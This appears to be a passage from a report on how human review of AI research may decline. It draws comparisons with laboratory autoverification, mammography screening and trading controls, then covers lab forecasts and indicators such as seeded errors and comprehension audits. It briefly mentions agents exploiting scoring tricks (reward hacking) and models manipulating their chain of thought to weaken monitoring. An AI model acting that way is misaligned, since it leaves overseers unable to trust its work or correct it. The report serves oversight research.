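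Later decisions relied on better warnings. OpenAI used expert assessments as well as automated benchmarks to judge Astra's cybersecurity abilities, so people did examine some of the evidence closely. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the leaders acted on warnings from the alignment tests. But a bug in those tests could have made the model look honest, and OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts how many people had read the test code, or whether anyone had planted a mistake to see if a reviewer would find it.

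## What happened to human checks when other work was automated?

Before AI labs, other organisations also produced more than their staff could check. Hospital laboratories, breast-cancer screening programmes and stockbrokers used to have people examine every item, and all three have given part of that work to software. Their experience helps test predictions that otherwise rest on a year or two of data from AI companies.

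### Laboratories that release results automatically

When a hospital machine measures the potassium in a blood sample, someone has to decide whether the result is fit to send to the doctor. Traditionally, a technician checked it first, then a clinical biochemist considered whether the sample had spoiled and whether the result made sense for that patient. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes how staff who must quickly judge vast numbers of reports inevitably tire.

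Under autoverification, software applies fixed rules and releases any result that passes all of them. One common rule compares the result with the patient's previous one. Another holds back results that can't both be true, such as more albumin than total protein, since albumin is a protein.

Krasowski, Davis and colleagues report in *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (2014) that the University of Iowa's laboratory increased the share of test results it released automatically from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. Staff still handled about one result in 200, mostly from samples that needed diluting by hand or looked wrong.

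Iowa's rate is unusually high. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time for clinical chemistry* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes a Turkish hospital where software released 71% of results, but released every result for only 21% of tubes. A tube usually goes through several tests, and a person has to return to it if any result is held. If results passed independently, four or five tests per tube would produce roughly this gap. An AI lab could see the same effect if software cleared most parts of each experiment but most experiments still had a part that needed human review. Median waits at the hospital also fell by only 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 for routine ones.

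Laboratories justify automatic release by first running the rules alongside people. The Turkish hospital did this for about six months and some 1.3 million results. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter arrangement at a Chinese laboratory group. The software counts the reports that pass its rules and that a person then issues unchanged. Automatic release begins only when the count reaches a target, such as 3,000. If someone later corrects a passed report because a rule was wrong or missing, the count returns to zero and automatic release stops.

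Laboratories publish much less about errors than about release rates. Jin and colleagues say that 3.5 million automatic reports drew no clinical complaints, but a doctor who receives a wrong but plausible number has no reason to complain. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, two senior technologists re-examined 151 of the 4,540 results that passed in a trial run and found no missed errors. A sample that small can't rule out an error rate of nearly 2%, which would be about 90 of the 4,540 results.

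A Thai hospital has better evidence because it could compare its rules with manual cell counts. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) found that the hospital's fixed rules caught 89% of the results that needed review, but also held back more than half of those that didn't. A machine-learning model caught 95% and held back only 19% of the results that didn't need review. So fixed rules that seem cautious can still miss one in nine results that need review, and the release rate doesn't show this.

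Comparing software with staff opinion is less informative because staff disagree. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022), seven reviewers judged the same 328 reports. The software's rules had passed 255 of these. One reviewer would have held back 6 of the 255, and another would have held back 45.

### The Swedish screening trial

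In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could be used to choose which women needed the second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

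This cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That implies about one scan in eight still got a second reader, assuming every woman would otherwise have had exactly two readings.

The number of missed cancers was the hardest outcome to measure, so the trial counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published these results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

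| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20% more. So the trial shows that AI-supported reading isn't much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. The higher share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant.

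This is far stronger evidence for reducing human review than any AI lab has published. It took almost five years to collect, from the start of recruitment in April 2021 to the publication of the interval-cancer results in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which the researchers used to check for harm.

The MASAI trial supports a smaller change than Iowa's, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. In the terms used for AI research, review coverage stayed at 100% and only the second check was reserved for exceptions. The trial doesn't show what would happen if a programme removed the last reader.

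### Trading limits and Knight Capital

American stockbrokers once needed a registered principal, a licensed supervisor, to review and endorse every transaction in writing, under the retired rule *3010. Supervision* from FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Since December 2014, brokers have been able to concentrate on the riskiest transactions instead of examining each one in detail, as FINRA's *SEC Approves New Supervision Rules* (2014) explains. If software picks the transactions, a principal must review its settings and is responsible for any flaws in them.

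Written endorsement was too slow to stop a malfunctioning computer. By 2010, trading algorithms could place more than 1,000 orders a second. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) calculated that a faulty algorithm that went unnoticed for two minutes could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Some brokers also let customers send orders straight to an exchange without first checking them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), known as the market access rule, ended this practice.

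The rule requires automatic controls that reject an order if it looks erroneous or would put the broker or customer over a preset credit or capital limit. People set the limits and review the controls every year, and the chief executive certifies them. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The SEC had no equivalent of the MASAI trial and relied instead on past trading errors and on reasoning about what could go wrong. The rule partly filled a gap that automation had already created.

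Knight Capital, a large broker, showed on 1 August 2012 what can happen when a limit exists but doesn't stop anything. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new trading code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. Because of a 2005 change that nobody had retested, the function no longer stopped once it had filled a customer's order. In 45 minutes it turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

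The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but this was the software equivalent of nominal review, because Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block new orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that lagged behind the market and didn't display the limits. They had no procedure for disconnecting the system, and when they removed the new code from the seven working servers, those servers began to malfunction too.

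Two inexpensive checks might have prevented the loss. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server, and that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it. Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once people stop approving individual orders, careful human review of changes to the system that handles them matters more. For an AI lab, this would include any change to its permission classifier or monitoring software.

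A mistake at Citigroup ten years later allows a direct comparison between limits and warnings. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, a London trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong box and created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible, and the trader dismissed every warning that traders could override. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* says traders could easily click through these warnings.

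Limits that the trader couldn't override stopped $248 billion of the order, and later controls held up much of the rest. The trader cancelled what remained after 14 minutes, but by then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Its New York desk had a hard limit on the total size of such orders, but its London desk didn't. The warnings failed much as permission prompts did with Anthropic's paid testers. The fixed limits were incomplete, but they prevented a far larger loss.

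Setting limits can become a formality too. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists brokers' recent failings, including setting limits at unreasonable levels and having weak procedures for approving changes to limits during the day.

### What the cases share

In all three fields, people paid less attention to individual items and more to exceptions and rules. They also kept making the rarer decisions with larger possible losses, such as those about a broker's total exposure, as the value-of-a-check rule predicts. The fields differ in how reliably mistakes are discovered.

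| Work | What people used to check | What people check now | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | Every result | Held results, and the rules | A repeat test or a count by hand |
| Mammograms in MASAI | Every scan, twice | Every scan once, the riskiest twice | Further tests, or a diagnosis within about two years |
| Share trading | Every transaction | Risky transactions, and the limits | Unwanted positions and losses, often within minutes |
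| AI experiments | The design, results and conclusion | Mostly unpublished | A later experiment, or never |

Reducing review looks safest where someone measured errors against known correct answers. MASAI counted the cancers that screening had missed, and the Thai hospital's comparison exposed weak rules that might otherwise have looked sound. Knight could have made a simple check, since 212 orders should not produce 4 million trades, but it didn't. Three cases can't prove the general point, and failures in other fields may be harder to find because fields with measurable errors also produce the best records.

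### Where the comparison with AI research breaks down

Individual agent actions and routine code changes resemble these cases most closely. There are many of them, and a lab can often tell whether a command deleted the wrong files or a change broke a program. The lab could follow the Chinese laboratories and allow automatic approval only after people had approved several thousand similar actions without changes.

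But that method depends on reviewers paying attention. Suppose one in every 1,000 actions that the software passes is harmful. If reviewers catch every harmful action, the software has only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a correction. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance rises to about two thirds. A lab would therefore need to plant known mistakes as well as count approvals.

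The checks used in blood-testing laboratories are much less suited to research experiments. A laboratory can catch a bad result by testing the sample again, but repeating a badly designed experiment gives the same misleading answer. Planting flaws can measure how well reviewers find known kinds of mistake, but it reveals little about how well they would find kinds nobody has thought of.

AI research also changes faster than these methods can keep up with. Even in screening, the software changed during the research. MASAI used version 1.7, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. That is probably an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second reader, and the trial didn't test version 2.1.

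AI labs replace their models within months. They could still gather plenty of cases in that time, since a lab that merges 10,000 code changes a month produces 5,000 in about two weeks. But they can't speed up the discovery of flaws that take a year of use to appear. By then, the lab may have replaced both the agent that made the mistake and the AI reviewer that missed it.

AI research differs most from these earlier cases in that it produces its own future reviewers. A blood analyser doesn't write the rules that check its results, and Knight's trading system didn't choose the firm's limits. If a misleading experiment leads a lab to train on data that makes models overlook a certain flaw, the next agents may introduce that flaw more often and the next AI reviewer may catch it less often. Training can also reward an agent for whatever gets past a check, as the scoring tricks in Anthropic's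 April project showed, whereas blood samples don't adapt to the rules.

A lab could limit this problem by keeping a private set of known mistakes out of all training data and testing every new AI reviewer on it before use. Similarly, the accreditation standards that Jin and colleagues cite already require hospital laboratories to test automatic release before relying on it. California's SB 53 does not require such a test for an AI reviewer that replaces a person.

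## What do labs and forecasters expect?

AI companies and outside forecasters have published several predictions of when AI will be able to do most AI research. They say much less about how closely people will check that research, so readers have to infer the expected amount of review mainly from the role each forecast gives people.

### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it has changed how it describes that system. In October 2025, Sam Altman spoke of a fully automated "legitimate AI researcher". In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) took this to mean an AI that handles entire research projects by itself. Altman called the date an "internal goal" and said OpenAI might miss it, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

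By June 2026, OpenAI's goal sounded more modest. Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that AI systems may do "a significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028, "in tandem with our own researchers". In September, OpenAI described a system that can work "under human supervision".

Under the October version, people might see a project only once it was finished. The later versions include more human involvement but don't specify how much. A "significant fraction" could be 30% or 90%, and a supervisor could check every result or just send the next instruction.

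The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treats OpenAI's June wording as a retreat and leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. The change may be smaller than it looks, because Pachocki had already said in March that people should be in charge and set the goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* quotes him as also expecting "a whole research lab in a data center".

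Altman and Pachocki expect "deciding what is worth doing" to be a key long-term role for people. People in that role would still review research directions, and probably large training runs, but they wouldn't have to read code or check whether an experiment supports its conclusion. In the easy-problems-first example, they could decide that learning mathematics faster is a worthwhile goal and never find out that the easy problems were also better written.

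The target also depends on whether OpenAI can trust its monitoring. AI companies check for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Kahn reports that Pachocki warned this method is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning and do some complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. OpenAI could therefore have a capable automated researcher in March 2028 and still not trust it to work with little supervision.

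### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three possible futures and gives no dates for them. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more data and computing power don't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has levelled off.

In the second scenario, AI does much of the development work while people set research directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading toward this scenario. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, and people mostly oversee and verify the work of a "virtual lab" of AI systems.

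People would still check the work in the second and third futures, but they couldn't do so very closely. Anthropic suggests that in the second, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 to 100,000. Each employee would be responsible for the output of 100 to 1,000 people. In an eight-hour day, they would have about half a minute to five minutes to judge what one person would have produced in a day. People would have to rely on samples, summaries or automatic checks, and Anthropic expects them to build verification systems with AI.

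The third future leaves even less room for human approval. Anthropic expects the pace of progress in that future to depend entirely on computing power and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient methods. If so, agents can't spend much time waiting for people. People would have to review the work very quickly, while it continues, or after it is too late to stop it.

Anthropic's expectations largely assume that current trends will continue. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, and at that rate models could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. It is less certain whether models will acquire research judgement, but Anthropic points out that they have picked up other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny. It also argues that research would keep accelerating even if people still had to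 choose the directions, because each person could direct far more work.

Boris Cherny's "Steps of AI Adoption" describes Anthropic as moving from step 3, where people handle only the exceptions, towards step 4, where "the loop is fully closed" and people only state what they want and look at what the automatic checks flag. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step requires documentation that people can understand. Cherny's scale has no dates. It describes software development in general, so it doesn't imply that people will stop signing off on large training runs.

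Anthropic gives its customers similar advice in *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to developing software with AI. It recommends replacing line-by-line human review with layers of AI review and keeping people for "regulated and critical code". In a research lab, it can be hard to tell which code is critical. A short script that calculates the score on a safety test may look routine, but an error in it could mislead everyone deciding whether to release a model.

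### What the companies have at stake

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, and customers get less out of an agent if people have to read everything it writes. The Decoder suggests that companies may be adopting AI too slowly to deliver the revenue growth that both firms need. Both firms therefore have a commercial reason to predict that human review will shrink. They also have to reassure regulators and a worried public, which gives them a reason to emphasise that people will stay in charge. It is hard to tell which pressure influences a given forecast more.

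Vague targets make the problem worse, because the company can decide for itself whether it has met them. OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It could likewise announce success in March 2028 with a system that still needs a lot of help, or with one that gets very little supervision.

Outsiders can test a forecast better once they define its terms. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, restates Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" in testable terms and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls for more precise predictions that include intermediate steps. A useful prediction about review might state what share of experiment reports people will read in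 a given year.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known outside forecast is AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI learns to code autonomously in 2027 and then speeds up AI research. The authors never all held that date as their best guess. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland says the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. (A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.) Kokotajlo has said that by the time they published it, the authors' timelines were longer than the scenario's.

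AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then moved its forecasts later before moving them earlier. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner reported that the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. But the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The group's August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

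In that update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It judged the "Coding Automation" chapter for early 2026 very accurate. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the measured gap was about seven months. However, China hadn't merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and the group doubted that American labs had reached the predicted level of security. AI's effect on research speed was further behind schedule than most other measures.

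The group's forecasts centre on a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could easily reach this point while people still review a lot of its code. Suppose a lab's engineers produce 1 unit of useful software a day without AI, AI agents produce 5 without people, and the two together produce 20. The lab would rather lose the engineers than the agents, so it has reached the milestone. But losing the engineers would still cut its output by three quarters, and much of their contribution might be review.

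One of the group's methods for dating the milestone is simple enough to work through. It starts with the coding speedup, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI, and assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(speedup needed − 1) ÷ (speedup now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speedup of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. If the current speedup were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be April 2030.

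The evidence for these inputs is fairly weak. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that the speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is an average from a later survey. The group accepts that staff probably overestimate their speedup, but argues that this would distort the doubling time only if the bias had grown a lot. Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time is longer than the surveys imply, partly because he defers to other researchers who think the speedup is growing more slowly. The group also used two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can do, and all three gave similar dates. That is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

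These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out laws that would slow it down and, presumably, labs that choose to wait for their reviewers. The forecasters don't necessarily want AI to develop that fast. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal from the forecasters to cap the computing power used for capabilities research and require a delay before labs use a new model for AI research.

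Even at full speed, the dates are uncertain. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives a 60% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. One reason for caution is that labs may not be able to trust the models' output, so gains in technical skill would speed up the work less than the trend suggests. People would presumably have to keep checking that output in the meantime.

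### Research without human inspection

Lu and colleagues, who built the AI Scientist, propose fully automated AI research that no human inspects, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The startup Recursive also supports AI that improves itself, and describes automated methods for catching reward hacking. Both developers acknowledge that making such research safe is an unsolved problem.

The results so far don't support removing people from important research. People still had to pick The AI Scientist's most promising work, and its AI reviewer accepted too many weak papers. Automatic checks for reward hacking are useful, but the agents in Anthropic's April project found tricks that the researchers hadn't predicted.

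A lab could reasonably skip most human checks on small experiments, because a bad result wastes little computing power. In Andrej Karpathy's open-source project *autoresearch*, for example, agents run experiments on a small language model using a single GPU, and nobody reviews the intermediate steps.

Bodkin and colleagues, by contrast, want human oversight to remain mandatory until a lab can make a strong safety case for removing it, and would not accept AI review as adequate before then. But human review hasn't passed such a test either, and the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Bodkin and colleagues would address this by testing people's understanding as well. They estimate that a three-month trial of 22 comprehension audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time but only about 150 hours from the lab's staff, excluding initial set-up. This is little time for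 a large lab, though the audits would cover only a small sample of the work.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 AI researchers about automating AI research, and 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 73%. Some doubted that anyone could define a useful red line, a limit that developers must not cross. One argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. Rules about review have the same weakness. "A person must approve every training run" is concrete and easy to enforce, but a person could satisfy it by approving every run without reading the proposal.

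### From a capability to the end of review

Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Before a lab replaces a reviewer with a capable AI, it still has to trust the AI, find that human review is no longer worth the cost, change its rules and break old habits.

Labs will take longer to trust AI with some kinds of review than with others. To be 95% confident that an AI reviewer misses fewer than 5% of serious flaws, a lab would need to see it catch about 59 in a row. The lab could plant that many flaws in code changes within days. But if it starts four large training runs a year, it would need almost 15 years to test the reviewer on 59 real proposals, even if every one were flawed. Mock proposals would be quicker, but they may not contain the flaws that matter most.

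Cost could end some reviews sooner. In the earlier example of a large training run, human review cost $290,000 and caught 30% of serious mistakes, with each catch worth $50 million. Review stops paying for itself when the chance of a serious mistake falls from 5% to below about 1.9%. Better agents could reduce the chance that far. So could an AI reviewer that caught just over 60% of the mistakes before human review, if people still caught 30% of the rest. But if the lab also counted harm to outsiders, human review would remain worthwhile for much longer.

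Rules may only briefly delay a decline in human review, since companies can rewrite the policies that require most approvals. Habit could delay it longer. People still review nearly 80% of ordinary changes in public AI repositories, although coding agents have been available for more than a year.

Human review can also decline before AI is ready to replace it. Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, even though it relies on an imperfect classifier, because the alternative was usually a tired person clicking "approve". If researchers stop reading experiment reports carefully, labs may give that work to AI reviewers for the same reason, well before those reviewers match an attentive specialist.

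## Which indicators would show a change early?

A lab's researchers could stop reading experiment reports carefully without the lab changing any rule or announcing anything. A useful indicator would reveal this while the lab could still respond, and would show whether human review was shrinking, continuing in name only, or persisting. The figures that labs publish most readily, such as how often people approve or interrupt an agent's work, are poor indicators because they depend on both the quality of the work and how carefully people check it.

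Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Many of them, such as headcount and spending on computing power, reveal little about human review. Four are much more relevant because they track what agents may do without approval, how researchers spend their time, how people use AI in large decisions, and how many defects remain after different levels of oversight. None of the four directly measures how many mistakes reviewers catch, which can be measured by planting errors in the work and counting how many they find.

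### Two labs with the same approval rate

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, which is equally consistent with excellent agents and inattentive users. In a simplified example, two hypothetical labs each review 1,000 pieces of agent work and reject 30, and neither ever rejects good work.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Mistakes in the work | 33 | 300 |
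| Mistakes that reviewers catch | 30 | 30 |
| Mistakes that reviewers miss | 3 | 270 |

Each lab knows only its approval rate and how many mistakes its reviewers caught. Now suppose that each plants 50 known mistakes among those 1,000 items. Lab A's reviewers catch 45 of them and Lab B's catch 5, so the catch rates are 90% and 10%. The labs can then estimate how many real mistakes there were:

real mistakes ≈ real mistakes caught ÷ catch rate on seeded errors

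That gives 30 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 33 for Lab A and 30 ÷ 0.1 = 300 for Lab B. Lab A has good agents and attentive reviewers, while Lab B's reviews are nominal.

The estimate is accurate only if reviewers catch planted mistakes at the same rate as real ones. If Lab A's reviewers catch 90% of planted mistakes but only 45% of real ones, the work contained about 67 real mistakes and the reviewers missed 37, not the estimated 3. The most realistic mistakes to plant are probably ones that agents made and the lab found late. In the easy-problems-first experiment, a good choice would be a version of the report in which some of the final test problems had slipped into the training data.

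Fifty seeds are plenty for telling a 10% catch rate from a 90% one, but detecting small changes takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%, a lab would need about 40 seeds before the fall and 40 after it. For a fall from 60% to 50%, it would need nearly 400 each time. A lab could manage that many with code changes but could hardly do so with experiment reports, so for experiments this method will reveal a collapse in attention much sooner than a slow decline.

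Seeding mistakes takes up reviewers' time, and somebody has to remove every one before other people build on the work. Reviewers who know that some items are fake will also read more carefully. That improves review if the lab keeps seeding mistakes, but if it runs only one test a year, the result will overstate how carefully people normally read. The lab has to insert the mistakes, but outside evaluators should choose them and score the results, because a team that writes its own test has an incentive to make it easy.

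Chan and colleagues also propose controlled tests of whether a lab's oversight systems would notice an AI deliberately undermining its research.

### Permission lists

A permission list states which actions agents may take and how much human approval each one needs. Chan and colleagues suggest including actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, releasing models and opening sensitive data. For each, the company would give the default rule and any notable exceptions. This should take fairly little work, because a company that uses agents has to make these decisions anyway. Most of that work is collecting the rules from different teams and keeping them current.

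The company would have to compile the list, but outside evaluators could check it against the actual settings. A detailed list might expose security weaknesses, but a summary, such as whether agents can change production code on their own, would be less sensitive.

Changes to permission lists are the best early sign of shrinking review, because a lab normally has to change a rule before people can stop approving something. But users may start skipping approvals before the list changes. In Claude Code, many users wrote their own rules to skip prompts before automatic approval became the default.

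A list doesn't help detect nominal review, because an entry such as "A researcher approves every experiment report" stays true however little of each report the researcher reads.

### Where researchers' time goes

Chan and colleagues would use software to classify researchers' screen activity as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents or reviewing agents' output. They rate this as moderately feasible. Somebody has to build the software, and many employees will dislike having it on their machines. Outside organisations could supply the tool, and companies could report only the average share of time in each category. OpenAI's November report included a section on where its researchers spend their time, which suggests that companies are willing to publish something on the subject.

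The share of time people spend on review can be very misleading on its own, because it can rise while the time spent on each item falls. Suppose 100 researchers work 40 hours a week and spend 20% of that time reviewing 2,000 items, or 24 minutes per item. If a year later they spend 30% of their time on review but agents produce 12,000 items, each item gets six minutes.

Minutes of review per item is the indicator to watch, because it should be among the first to change when review is becoming nominal. It falls as soon as there is more work than the reviewers can keep up with, before anyone knows whether they are missing more flaws. It can also fall because a clearer display saves time, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Screen time also excludes any thinking researchers do away from the screen, when they may spot a flaw.

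### AI's part in large decisions

Chan and colleagues propose a short survey about decisions such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. The people involved would record whether an AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged, or raised a risk that changed the decision. They would also say how crucial the AI was and what oversight they exercised over it.

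Filling in the form takes minutes if the company adds it to its existing sign-off process. Defining which decisions count as high-stakes is harder. The answers could also reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect this metric, among others, in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

Staff may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations, and they may not know what that role was. If an agent chose which of forty results to put in a memo, a committee could honestly report that AI "provided analysis" without ever learning that the agent had left out the unflattering results.

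A record of what people changed in the AI's proposals would probably be more useful than a rating of how much the AI mattered. If leaders used to reject or amend one proposal in four and now accept them all, their review may have become nominal, or the proposals may have improved. With four large runs a year, it would take several years to be sure that the change wasn't due to chance.

### Defects by level of oversight

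The most direct of the four metrics is also the most expensive. For a random sample of agents' work, including code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how an agent monitored a training run, the company would record what kind of human review each item had and how much AI helped with the review. It would then track which defects turned up, when, and how serious they were. Only the company has the necessary records. Because many items mix human and AI work, it may need a system for labelling which parts an agent wrote.

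Reviewed items should have a lower rate of remaining defects than similar unreviewed items if review works, and about the same rate if it has become nominal. The comparison can mislead if the reviewed items were riskier to begin with. Suppose people review the 1,000 riskiest changes, 200 of which contain a serious mistake, and catch half of those mistakes. Defects then remain in 10% of the reviewed changes. If 2% of the unreviewed, routine changes have a defect, reviewed work looks five times worse even though review removed 100 serious mistakes. To avoid this, a lab could choose some routine changes at random for review and compare them with the routine changes it didn't choose.

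Recent work will also seem to have fewer defects than it does, because people haven't had time to find them. The eight-week limit that Bodkin and colleagues used for public code captured more than 97% of reviews and comments in the periods they checked. Defects in experiments would need a much longer window, and some are never found. Researchers can also reasonably disagree about whether an analysis has a defect.

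### Which indicators move first

Agents' success rates should change before any measure of human review does, because a lab has more reason to relax a check once agents do the task well. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Given those rates, people will probably stop watching training runs well before they stop checking inference code. But agents still fail at about one training-run check in five, and success rates don't show whether a lab has actually reduced review.

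If review then shrinks openly, the permission list changes next, followed by coverage. If review becomes nominal instead, neither of these changes, but the number of items per reviewer rises, minutes per item fall, and the catch rate on seeded errors drops soon after. Missed defects turn up last, perhaps when somebody tries to build on a false result six months later.

Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics are lagging, and that there may be little time left to intervene by the time one looks alarming. They also warn that a small change can matter a great deal. If choosing the research direction is the last task left to people, handing it to agents might barely affect a company-wide average.

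Bodkin and colleagues look for earlier signs in records of researchers' conversations with agents. They suggest measuring how concrete people's instructions are, how often they probe or redirect the agent, how long they spend inspecting its output, and whether they correct its documentation. Most of these measures require access to internal records, and nobody has tested whether they predict how well people understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues say that even if they do, steady numbers wouldn't prove that researchers understand the work, so they would ask the researchers to find out.

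### How a comprehension audit works

A comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Auditors pick a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. A contribution may contain hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer questions about all of it, including the parts that agents did.

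The auditors need specialist technical knowledge and access to the code and records. They prepare without telling the team, then give short notice of a meeting that might last up to 90 minutes. Team members can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. They must also say which answers they learned only after finishing the contribution, because the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it.

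The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process it followed, and have a good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers across the field struggle to do that. Team members can divide this knowledge among themselves, as long as someone can answer questions about each important aspect.

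Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the questioning with an invented team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team explains the overall design well. An auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team's leader answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking. But the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The leader doesn't know whether that has ever happened. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed all its pull requests.

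| Grade | When auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team adequately explains every part they examine | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a non-critical part, or knowledge left with a departing colleague | The team must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part | Work on the contribution stops, as does any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem |

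After repeated failures, or one failure in a critical system, a unit would lose the right to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. A team that doesn't meet the auditors in time faces the same restrictions until it does. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

An audit tests whether a team understands its work, not whether its conclusions are right. In another invented case, an engineer gets a strange result, reruns the test, reports the second run, and admits having no good reason to discard the first. The engineer passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because Bodkin and colleagues don't treat errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. This makes the grade easier to interpret, but a team could pass its audit and still draw the wrong conclusion from the easy-problems-first experiment. Audits therefore can't replace a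 measure of how many mistakes reviewers catch.

### How many audits are enough?

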